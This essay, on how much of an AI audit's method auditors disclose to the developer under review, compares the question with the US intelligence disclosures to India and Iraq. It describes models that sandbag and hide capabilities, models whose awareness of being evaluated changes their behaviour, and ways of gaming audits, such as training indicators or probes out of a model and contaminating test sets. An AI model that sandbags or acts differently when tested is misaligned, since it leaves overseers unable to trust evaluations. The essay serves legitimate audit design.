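# How Much of an Audit's Methods to Disclose to the Developer under Review

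## Audits, their methods, and the audits that follow

An AI audit is an independent examination of a developer's models, systems or practices against stated claims or standards. The auditor's method is anything the auditor uses to reach a finding, from the published criteria down to a single test question. Arms inspectors, bank supervisors and financial auditors have long had to decide how much of their method to disclose to the party they examine. The question has become a practical one in AI because the same auditors now return to the same developers with each new model.

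Suppose an auditor tests a new model on a dangerous task, such as one step of a cyberattack, and the model does badly. The auditor then briefly trains a copy of it on one correct solution, and the score rises far more than a single example could plausibly explain. The auditor reports that the model already had the capability and hid it. The developer's head of safety reads the finding and asks how the auditor reached it.

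The case is invented, but the technique is real. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately performs below its ability, for instance to stay under a threshold that would trigger safety measures. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a team of testers tried to identify sandbagging models. The UK government's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the exercise. Testers who worked only from the models' outputs failed to detect models that imitated a weaker one well. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out its full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score alone doesn't prove that a model was hiding its ability.

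That last result gives the developer a fair reason to ask for the audit's methods. Its staff cannot tell from the bare finding whether it reflects a hidden capability or a false alarm, and they don't know what to repair. But if the auditor discloses the tasks, the demonstration and the size of jump it treats as suspicious, the staff can remove that particular jump, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether they also removed the concealment. The auditor then has to test again when the next model arrives.

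### Who audits the developers, and how often

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as outside verification of frontier developers' safety and security claims, plus evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It counts general-purpose systems as "frontier" if they are no more than a year behind the best. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, by this definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the access of an ordinary user, worked under confidential one-off contracts, and assessed one model at a single point in time. The closest work to an audit included a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Brundage and colleagues placed that review at the lowest of their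 four levels of assurance, where an auditor spends a few weeks and takes much of what the company states on trust.

Outside evaluators gained closer access to AI developers in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access, and named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups that would work inside the company. Government bodies, chiefly the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release.

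The term "embedded" covers a wide range of arrangements. METR has six people at Anthropic with company hardware and desks. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

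Audits need to be repeated because their findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask auditors to state in each report what would make it obsolete, such as substantial further training, and when they will repeat the evaluation. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold because the weapons haven't fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

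METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its publications, includes four engagements with Anthropic in under seven months. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and another in March 2026, published an attack exercise against Anthropic's internal monitoring later that March, and reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research in May. Anything METR disclosed in the first engagement could have worked against it in any of the next three.

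### The seven parts of a method

A developer who asks "How did you find it?" may be asking for any of seven things, and an auditor can disclose some of them without disclosing the rest.

*Criteria* are the claims or standards against which the auditor judges. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes basing the whole audit on the developer's own safety claims, which the auditor then tries to verify or falsify. METR (2026) did something similar in its May review of a report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

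The *choice of targets* determines which models, training runs, systems or teams the auditor examines. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (tests of whether models behave as intended).

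*Timing* is when the auditor looks and how much warning the developer gets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model shortly before release could not have caught incidents such as the one in which OpenAI's agents breached the company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

*Procedures* are the steps an auditor takes, such as prompting the model, reading its internal states, training a copy of it, or interviewing staff. In the opening case, the procedure was the brief training on one solution. *Test items* are the individual questions, tasks or scenarios the auditor puts to the model, such as a question about a chemical agent and its answer key.

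Auditors use *indicators and thresholds* to turn observations into findings. An indicator is an observable sign from which the auditor infers a hidden fact, and a threshold is how strong that sign must be before the auditor acts on it. In the opening case, the jump in score was the indicator, and a rule like "investigate any jump above twenty points" would set the threshold.

The last category is *sources*, the people and records from which the auditor learned where to look. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week, and a server log might confirm it. Disclosing the conversation, rather than just the log, could end the engineer's career.

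### Who might receive the details

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), distinguishes three audiences for an evaluation: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight institutions, and developers, who may need detailed findings to fix problems. Two of these groups are too broad for deciding how much of an audit's methods to disclose, so a list of five recipients is more useful.

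- The developer's safety staff investigate the finding and decide what to do about it.
- The developer's training staff choose the data and rewards that shape the next model.
- Regulators may need to act on the finding or to check the auditor.
- Other auditors could reuse the method, or attempt to reproduce the result.
- The public includes customers and journalists, and also anyone who wants to misuse the model.

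The division between training staff and audit staff inside the developer matters most, because training staff can turn a test item into a training example, deliberately or not. In a small company, or late in a release schedule, the same person may do both jobs. Some outside work is meant for the training side. Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, and ITPro reports that the primary audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. That is a good service, but it is hard to see how the same tests could later serve as an independent check on the models they helped to shape.

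Auditors already write for more than one reader. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own account, describes a private report for each participating company and a public one. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. A disclosure tier is a group of recipients together with the level of detail it may receive. The tier for other auditors can include colleagues at the same organization. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

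### Why the developer asks and the auditor hesitates

The developer's best argument for disclosure is that knowing the auditor's methods helps it fix what the audit finds, since a fault is hard to fix if one cannot reproduce it. Brundage and colleagues record that pre-deployment tests by the British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Disclosure also helps the developer reply to the audit. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have set occasions to correct factual errors and answer preliminary conclusions. In the opening case, the developer could usefully reply that harmless models show the same jump, but only if it knew that the auditor had trained the model.

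Security is another reason. An outside team that has run its own tools on an unreleased model may have notes on a working way around the model's safeguards. The developer will want to know what the team knows and who else has those notes. Audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level of assurance and $1 million or more at the next level. A developer that knows the procedure can run it early on an unfinished model and avoid paying for a second failed audit.

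That saving also worries the auditor, because a procedure that the developer runs every week during training stops being an independent measurement, even if nobody intended that. A method is compromised when it detects less than it did because the audited party has learned about it. This harms later audits, often of models that don't exist yet. The standard example from outside AI is India, which hid preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests from American satellites after learning what the satellites could detect.

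A simpler reason to withhold audit methods is that some material is dangerous to share. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain instructions for building one, and a full record of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. ISED would keep both from the public, but would allow the hazardous test data to be shared with vetted recipients who have a need to know, and the record of the bypass with the developer. Hazard is therefore mainly a reason not to publish, and a much weaker reason to withhold information from the developer.

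Promises of confidentiality to sources are a reason to disclose less, since a source may need protection from the developer itself. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. Contract terms on confidentiality vary, so an auditor should find out what it can offer before it promises anything.

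### Three ways to lose a test

When an auditor discloses a method and the next model scores better, the auditor has to ask what improved. *Gaming* means improving an audit result, intentionally or not, without improving the property the audit should measure. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Overfitting* is the broader problem of a model, or a whole training process, fitting particular tests so closely that its scores stop predicting how it does on anything new. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently than in ordinary use. These problems can spoil a test in three quite different situations.

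In one case, the developer cheats. Staufer and colleagues note that companies under evaluation, in AI as elsewhere, have strong incentives to game audits and influence the reporting. A promise not to train on the test items gives very little protection against such a developer. The auditor has to withhold targets and items, and verify directly that the model under test is the one in use. Current practice can do little here. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, an audit at the lowest level cannot detect any intentional concealment, auditors at the next level assume the company is not actively deceiving anyone, and the two levels above that are not yet feasible.

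In another case, an honest developer optimises for the test without meaning to. The safety team receives a report with forty failed scenarios, and someone reasonably writes training examples that teach the right behaviour in similar situations. The next model passes all forty, but nobody knows whether it is safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees this problem in the alignment benchmarks that companies already report, where it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

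Agreements work when the developer is honest. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, retain or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. They also suggest canary data, distinctive material that an auditor plants among the test items to check later whether a model has trained on them. The other precaution is a held-out set of items that the developer has never seen, which the auditor keeps for later measurement. ISED warns that holding back a small share won't help much, because developers can generate synthetic training data from whatever test items are released.

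In the remaining case, the model itself recognises tests, through no fault of the developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that earlier joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A confidentiality agreement does little about this, since the model sees the test whenever the auditor runs it. It may help to make tests resemble ordinary work, or to rely less on tests and more on records of what models did in real use. Apollo's pilot will look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal deployment as well as in evaluations. Secrecy still helps a little, because a published account of how auditors build their scenarios can end up in the training data of later models, and ISED concedes that keeping public information out of training sets is generally difficult.

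The precautions don't substitute for one another. If the next model passes the forty old scenarios but fails forty from the held-out set, the auditor has good evidence of overfitting. If it passes both sets, the developer may have fixed the fault, or the model may have recognised all eighty scenarios as tests.

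## What India and Iraq learned from American intelligence

The Indian case began in December 1995, when the United States showed the Indian government a satellite photograph of India's own nuclear test site. In May 1998, Washington failed to notice that India was about to test there. The records support a weaker link between the photograph and that failure than people often describe. Iraq reportedly learned how American analysts worked from intelligence that Washington had given it about Iran. The evidence for this is much thinner than for the Indian case, but it shows another way to compromise a method.

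### From the photograph to the tests

India exploded its first nuclear device at Pokhran in 1974. Late in 1995, American satellites picked up preparations for another test. Burr (2013) collected declassified American records of the weeks that followed. On 10 December the State Department moved to express "grave concerns" to India. A few days later the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph of the site to A. N. Varma, the principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, and warned him that a test would backfire on India.

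Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, adds that Wisner showed the Indians the imagery because they had asked why Washington thought they were going to test. A developer's head of safety asks an auditor a similar question.

On 15 December the New York Times made the American suspicions public. President Clinton telephoned Rao, and India's foreign minister denied that his country had intended or prepared a test. Rao did not go ahead with a test. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) describes two more occasions when India came close to testing. In May 1996 Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose Hindu nationalist party (the BJP) had just taken office, authorised tests and then revoked the order because his government might not survive a confidence vote. The government fell after twelve days. In 1997 Prime Minister I. K. Gujral turned down the scientists who wanted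 to test.

Vajpayee returned to power in March 1998 on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", as Best (1998) noted in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report to Congress. Indian leaders told American officials that they were unlikely to act hastily. India set off three nuclear devices at Pokhran on 11 May and two more on 13 May. An administration official said afterwards that American satellites had detected nothing, according to *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998).

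### What the photograph added to the accusation

Wisner could have told Varma only the finding that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran. Since India already knew this, Varma would have learned only that the United States knew too.

Anyone who studies a photograph can also judge how small an object the satellite can pick out and how much of the site it covered. If the ambassador points to things in the picture as proof, he reveals which signs his analysts look for too.

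Clark describes imagery of vehicles and test equipment on the move. Burr's collection includes e-mails that circulated among American arms control staff that same week. They show that analysts were watching the cabling that runs down a test shaft to take measurements, the pile of dirt that would cover the device once it was in the hole, and the trucks and people coming and going. The analysts were often guessing. The cables seemed to change shape from one picture to the next, perhaps because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle, and one message called the view "clear as mud".

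Those e-mails were secret, but India hardly needed them. A government knows what is on its own test site and can compare the picture with the ground. A truck in the picture shows that the Americans can see trucks, and if a cable lay in the open that day but isn't in the picture, they probably missed it. An auditor who hands over evidence therefore discloses the method's limits as well as its strengths. A developer given every transcript the auditor flagged could compare them with its own logs and find out what the auditor overlooked.

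Before the 1998 tests, Indian army engineers did much of their work at night, returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn and covered the cables, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001). Clark gives a similar account and concludes that the 1995 protest had given India "an excellent understanding of the keys" that American imagery analysts used. The analysts had watched vehicles and cables, and India then hid both. But any army hiding digging from a satellite would probably hide those first, so the overlap alone is weak evidence that India learned from the protest.

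### How much of the surprise the photograph explains

Admiral David Jeremiah led the official inquiry into the missed warning. At his news conference (transcript in CIA, 1998), he said India had taken pains to hide anything it might have learned was valuable to the Americans. Asked whether earlier confrontations had helped India to hide, he answered that "we probably did suffer a little bit", and he blamed press reports as well as the ambassador. Asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he called it "about equal". Best was just as cautious, and told Congress only that the protest "may have provided the Indians insight" into American capabilities.

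More confident accounts, such as Clark's and Best's, rely on a single New York Times article of 25 May 1998 by Tim Weiner and James Risen. Weiner had also broken the story of the suspected test in 1995, and he wrote the 1991 article on which the Iraqi case depends. Much of what outsiders believe about both episodes therefore comes through one reporter.

India had other ways to learn. It ran its own space programme, and an Indian defence scientist says in *Pokharan ’98*, an article in the trade magazine Geospatial World, that his side had considerable information about where each satellite was and when it would pass. The news agency AP reported in May 1998 that American officials believed India had halted suspicious work whenever the satellites were overhead. It also reported that the CIA's director had told lawmakers India chose a season of frequent sandstorms, which blocked the view and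 covered tracks. None of this required a photograph from an ambassador. Some of the method was also in the scientific literature. In *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert*, Gupta and Pabian (1997) explained over nearly ninety pages how they had examined the 1995 allegations with commercial satellite images, news reports and published science.

The Americans also failed to examine much of the imagery they had. Jeremiah said in the CIA transcript that one analyst regularly covered the task and that a great deal of imagery ended up "on the cutting room floor". His inquiry had ten analysts study the record for about five days, and they could then piece together signs that something might be going on. He added that the site had shown similar activity for years, so the signs would have been hard to interpret at the time. Rediff's *Why the CIA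 failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) summarises a Washington Post report that a satellite had recorded bulldozers near the site on 8 May, three days before the first tests. An analyst raised the alarm only in the early hours of 11 May, and by the time experienced officers came in to review the evidence, India had announced its tests. If that report is right, India's concealment was good but incomplete, and a better-staffed office might have had up to three days' warning.

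Washington had also missed the 1974 test, two decades before Wisner showed anyone a photograph. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, published official assessments of the 1974 and 1998 failures and found them strikingly similar. The 1974 reviewers blamed India's low priority as a target and poor communication between agencies, and Jeremiah made much the same complaints in 1998. An auditor who misses something both before and after disclosing a method can't blame the second failure entirely on the disclosure.

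American satellites also kept working for a while after the disclosure. Fair writes that they reportedly detected new activity at Pokhran in the spring of 1996, a few months after the meeting with Varma, and that Washington protested again. But the satellites missed at least one nuclear device that the Indians had placed in a shaft. The method seems either to have become less effective or to have always had gaps.

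Apart from the indicators, Richelson raises the possibility that India's backing down in 1995 helped convince American analysts that it would not test in 1998. An auditor could easily make the same mistake about a developer who fixed the last problem promptly.

Taken together, the evidence suggests that the photograph made India's concealment somewhat better but probably didn't decide the outcome.

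### What Washington got in return

The 1998 tests came almost two years and five months after Wisner's protest. If the protest stopped a test in 1995, that delay is the benefit to weigh against the lost warning. Jeremiah believed that American intelligence had "probably averted a test" in 1995 and 1996. Krishnan Santhanam, the Indian scientist in charge of the abandoned test, partly supports him. According to the Indian newspaper DNA, Santhanam told a television channel that India had put its plans on hold because of apparent American pressure, although DNA's report dates the episode to 1994.

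Burr is more doubtful. He writes that Rao had authorised the preparations but was not going to approve a test, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. A State Department analyst reached a similar view in January 1996, and thought it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without letting them test. If they were right, the protest gained almost nothing, because Rao would not have gone ahead anyway.

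The loss was also smaller than it looks, because a warning is valuable only to the extent that someone can act on it. Jeremiah personally believed that Washington could not have talked Vajpayee's government out of testing in 1998. Fair agrees that the United States could have done little to dissuade India, but argues that it could have prepared for the aftermath, above all by working out how to reassure Pakistan. Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 May. A few days' notice would have been short for that kind of diplomacy, but better than none.

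So the United States gave up some chance of a warning that it could have done little with, for some chance of stopping a test. That seems reasonable, provided that the photograph was necessary.

Nobody can know for certain how the protest would have gone without the picture. The Indians had asked for the basis of the accusation, which was a reason to show it, since a government that hears only an accusation can deny it and carry on. But India already knew whether the accusation was true. Wisner had to convince Varma only that Washington really knew, and he might have managed that by naming the site and describing how far the work had got, without showing the picture. The threat of consequences and Clinton's call would have applied the same pressure either way, and within days the New York Times also reported what the satellites had found. The protest would therefore probably have kept much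 of its force without the picture, though this is a judgement about the state of mind of one prime minister, whom even his contemporaries found hard to read.

Jeremiah took a middle position, saying that intelligence has no value if it stays inside a building but that a government need not reveal everything. Once it has disclosed some indicators, he said, it has to get better at looking for others. Washington seems to have neglected to do this. Clark argues that after 1995 the analysts should have recognised the risk of relying so heavily on imagery. The Nuclear Weapon Archive blames a cut in the analysis of pictures of Pokhran at a time when the site deserved more attention. Showing the photograph was defensible, but failing to treat the method as weakened afterwards is harder to defend.

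### Iraq and the intelligence about Iran

The United States helped Iraq during its 1980–1988 war with Iran. For *Iraq Uses Techniques in Spying Against its Former Tutor, the US*, Weiner (1991) interviewed Graham Fuller, a former CIA national intelligence officer for the Middle East. Fuller said that the secret relationship began in 1983 and that Washington wanted the Iraqis to be ready for major Iranian offensives. Iraq received American assessments based on satellite information. The relationship cooled but continued after November 1986, when the world learned that the United States had also been selling arms to Iran.

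By February 1991 the United States was at war with Iraq. American military analysts told Weiner that the Iraqis had learned from the shared intelligence "how we did the assessments" and were using that knowledge to mislead them. They said Iraq was displaying decoy weapons, keeping its main military radio channels silent and painting airfields to look damaged. This made it harder for the Pentagon to judge what its bombing had achieved.

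Washington showed India a picture of its own territory, but it gave Iraq findings about an enemy. An army at the front can compare each report about the enemy with what its own soldiers see there. Over several years, it could work out what American satellites reliably detect and what they miss, even though each report may look harmless on its own. A developer that regularly read detailed audit reports on its competitors could learn an auditor's methods in a similar way. An auditor who considers only what the audited company will learn from a report would miss this risk.

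The evidence is thin, though. Fuller confirmed the sharing on the record, and General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, publicly confirmed that Iraq was painting damage onto airfields. The link between the two rests on analysts whom Weiner doesn't name. They were speaking during the war, while the deception was spoiling their own side's assessments, so they may have welcomed an explanation that blamed someone else's earlier decision. They also said that Soviet advisers had already taught Iraq deception techniques, which the American tips only improved, and that Iraq had bought dummy weapons from an Italian firm. Weiner doesn't compare what the satellites could detect before and after the sharing. The claim is plausible, but it isn't enough on its own to justify an audit policy. UN weapons inspectors, who came to Iraq after the war, still had reason to take it seriously.

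### Where an AI developer differs from a state

In both cases the United States had a good reason to share what it knew, and the harm appeared only years later. Nobody could measure that harm properly, because India and Iraq had also learned from other sources. An auditor who discloses a method to a developer should expect the same difficulty. If the next audit finds less, the disclosure will be only one of several possible explanations.

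The comparison is weaker here because an AI developer usually has more control over the test than India had over the satellites. American satellites photographed Pokhran without India's permission, and India couldn't see the photographs until Wisner showed it one. An AI auditor usually needs the developer's permission, and the model often runs on the developer's computers, where staff may be able to record every prompt. The developer can then learn part of the method from the test before the auditor has decided what to disclose.

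A developer can also train an indicator out of a model, even in good faith. It has to do so only once, and every copy of the model then carries the change. India, by contrast, had to hide its trucks and cables every night, and the bulldozers of 8 May show how easily one slip could undo that work.

The same evidence can do a developer far more good than the photograph did India, because Rao's government already knew what it was doing at Pokhran, whereas a developer may not know that its model is concealing a capability. An auditor therefore has both more to gain and more to lose from disclosure than Wisner had.

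Finally, the auditor and the developer have to keep working together. A compromised method therefore does harm sooner, because the next audit may be only months away, whereas India's next serious attempt to hide a test from Washington could have been years off. But the continuing relationship also gives the auditor influence that Wisner lacked. He had no practical way to keep his photograph from the engineers who would prepare the next test, while an auditor can limit by contract who sees the evidence and can return with a held-out set. Unlike India, a developer also has some reason to protect the auditor's method if it wants outsiders to believe its next audit.

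## Sorting an audit's methods by what disclosure would cost

Wisner's photograph gave away the target, the indicators and the limits of the satellite together. An AI auditor can usually separate the parts of a method, and the developer can know some of them without any harm to the next audit. Four questions help to tell which parts these are:

1. Could the developer, knowing this part, change the audit's result without changing the property that the audit measures?
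2. How cheaply could it do so?
3. Would the auditor notice?
4. What would it cost to replace this part once the developer knows it?

The auditor should consider each part of its methods separately, and can often decide whether to disclose it without working through every question below. If knowing the part would not let the developer change the result without fixing the underlying fault, disclosure does no harm to later audits. If it would, but doing so would take about as much work as fixing the fault, most developers will fix the fault. If the change would be easy but the auditor would notice it, the risk is tolerable because the auditor can throw out the result. If the change would be both easy and hard to notice, how long to keep the part secret depends on how much work it would take to replace. The auditor can disclose a test that took an afternoon to write as soon as the audit ends,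 but should keep one that took a year secret for as long as it means to use it.

The questions are about what the developer could do, regardless of what it intends. The auditor should answer them as if the training staff will read everything, unless it can keep the material from them and has some way to check that they haven't seen it.

In the audit that exposed a hidden capability, the auditor trained a copy of the model on one correct solution. Researchers have already published that procedure, so disclosing it does little harm. Disclosing the threshold is riskier, because a developer who knows that the auditor investigates jumps above twenty points can aim for nineteen. But the auditor can set a new threshold quickly, after rechecking how often harmless models exceed it. Disclosing the tasks does the most harm, because the developer can easily train on them and the auditor needs experts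 to write more.

The table applies the four questions to eight common parts of an audit. A generator is a program that writes new tasks from templates. An interpretability probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity for signs that, for example, the model takes a statement to be false. Only the ratings for the fixed question set and the generator are based on experiments. The others are judgements about how companies and models work.

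| Part of the method | Can the developer change only the result? | How cheaply? | Would the auditor notice? | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Rarely, if they state the property itself | At about the cost of complying | Usually | Low, but old and new results become hard to compare |
| Random-sampling rule | Only by tampering with the records | Expensive if there are many records | Often, if a second record exists | Almost nothing: draw again |
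| Fixed question set | Yes | Very cheap, even by accident | Seldom, without fresh questions | High |
| Generator of fresh tasks | Partly, by learning its patterns | Moderate | Often, if the auditor varies the patterns | Low per task, high for a new generator |
| Interpretability probe | Yes | Cheap for a team that has the probe | Seldom | High, and the new probe may not work |
| Document request | Yes, by withholding or rewriting | Moderate, since many people hold copies | Sometimes, from gaps and cross-references | Low |
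| Staff interviews | Yes, by coaching staff | Moderate, and rises with each person | Sometimes, when answers match too well | Low for new questions, high for lost trust |
| Whistleblower's tip | Yes, by removing what it points to | Cheap | Seldom | Often impossible to replace |

The probe's poor rating assumes that the developer gets the probe itself. A training team could then run it on every version of the model and keep the version that triggers it least, without anyone deciding to deceive. A developer told only that the auditor uses probes learns much less.

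Timing changes the ratings for documents and interviews. A list of wanted documents helps a dishonest developer in the week before the auditor arrives, but is of almost no use once the auditor holds copies. A tip from an employee stays sensitive for much longer. An auditor can replace a disclosed question set with time and money, but an engineer who sees a colleague exposed may never talk to an auditor again.

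### Why some methods survive full disclosure

Suppose a developer claims that its coding agents never switch off their monitoring during internal use. The auditor announces that it will read 300 of the month's 50,000 session records, drawn at random after the month ends. If the agents broke the rule in 1% of sessions, the sample would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every violation.

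A developer who knows all this and wants an even chance of passing has to bring the rate down to about 0.23%, which means preventing more than three quarters of the violations. The announcement barely helps, because the developer doesn't know which 300 records the auditor will read.

Whether or not the developer knows the sampling rule, it could still delete records or move the risky work to a system that the list leaves out. The auditor therefore needs an independent count of sessions, such as one based on bills for computing time.

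A fixed set of 300 questions is the same size but easy to game, because the auditor checks only part of what the developer claims. The claim covers every question of that kind, but the model needs only 300 answers to pass the test.

A published criterion can also differ from the property the auditor wants to assess. If the criterion is "The model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent," the developer can do little to meet it except make the model refuse. If it is "The model refuses at least 95% of such requests in English," the developer also learns that nobody will check French. The auditor can safely publish the first kind of criterion, but needs to ask the same four questions about a proxy like the second as about any other test.

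### What exposure does to a score

Researchers have measured the loss best for fixed question sets, because they can train a model on the questions and measure how its score changes. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models whose training data contained from zero to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a public set of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number. A single stray copy may therefore do little harm, though the largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

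That experiment doesn't show how much of a gain comes from memory and how much from practice at mathematics. Divyansh Singh's *LeakScale* (2026) removes the effect of practice by using 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task offers four values, only one of which works, and nothing in the task reveals which. A model that hasn't seen the answer therefore scores about 25%. Singh trained two copies of a model, giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages.

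The advantage also persisted when the tasks were changed, at 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording and 2.8 to 5.6 points after a deeper change to the structure of the data or commands. An auditor whose question set has leaked therefore can't count on rephrasing the questions to remove the advantage. The sizes mean little for real audits, because the training data repeated each arbitrary fact many times and the tasks tested only recall of those facts.

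A developer can also gain from data that merely resembles the test. Chatbot Arena was a popular leaderboard on which users put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. Its questions kept changing, which should have made it hard to game. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each version against a rival model on 500 difficult Arena questions.

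The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the same three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't carry over. Some of the gain may have been real improvement at answering Arena users, but a reader who took the leaderboard as a measure of general ability would have been misled.

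Part of the explanation is that users repeat questions. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. A generator that draws on a few templates has the same weakness, so it gets only a middling rating in the table.

Access to this data was also very uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Several of the researchers disclose that they had submitted models from Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard. The researchers also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. A company that can test many variants and publish only the best score gains an advantage without seeing any test questions. An auditor who lets a developer retake the test in private and report only one result gives it the same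 advantage.

### Telling contamination from improvement

A rising score on a known test may simply mean that the model got better. To separate the two, the auditor needs fresh questions of the same difficulty and an earlier model to compare with. Say the earlier model scores 60% on both sets, and the new one scores 85% on the known questions and 72% on the fresh ones. Of the 25-point rise, 12 points reflect ability that carries over to new questions and 13 do not. In general:

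inflation = rise on the known questions − rise on the fresh questions

The subtraction works only if the fresh questions are as hard as the known ones, and with a few dozen questions in each set, even a large gap may be chance. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, took unusual care over this in 2024. The known test was GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a matched set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models.

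The new problems were matched to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers, and the match was then tested on people. Given five problems, one of them new, 19 annotators picked the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in fifteen minutes. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021 scored about the same on both sets.

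Other models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, while the leading models at the time showed little or none. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. But even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved over half of the new problems, so it had also learned some arithmetic.

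These models are long out of date, but they still illustrate why contamination and inflation are separate findings. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test out of only that model's training data. They preferred the explanation that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. A developer can therefore admit that a test was in the training data and still have a model that deserves its score.

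Deliberately training a model on test questions can also improve its performance on other tests. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models and reports that training one version on benchmark questions also raised its scores on some benchmarks left out of the training data, by as much as 17 points on the medical question set CareQA. An auditor who finds its scenarios in the training data should test for improvement on fresh ones before concluding that the developer fixed nothing.

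Models don't always do better on published questions than on fresh ones. *GIM* (2026) compares 47 model configurations on the public and private parts of a benchmark. The two sets of ability estimates correlate at about 0.97, and no configuration stands out for doing better on the public part. So publication doesn't immediately ruin a test, but a small gap soon after publication is weak evidence of what the gap will be two years later.

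### When the auditor has no matched set

OpenAI looked for direct signs of memorization when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two faults that are easy to confuse. The first is flaws in the tasks themselves, which are separate from contamination. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole set), mostly automatic checks that rejected correct solutions or required features missing from the task description.

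The other fault was that models had been exposed to the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to fifteen turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID.

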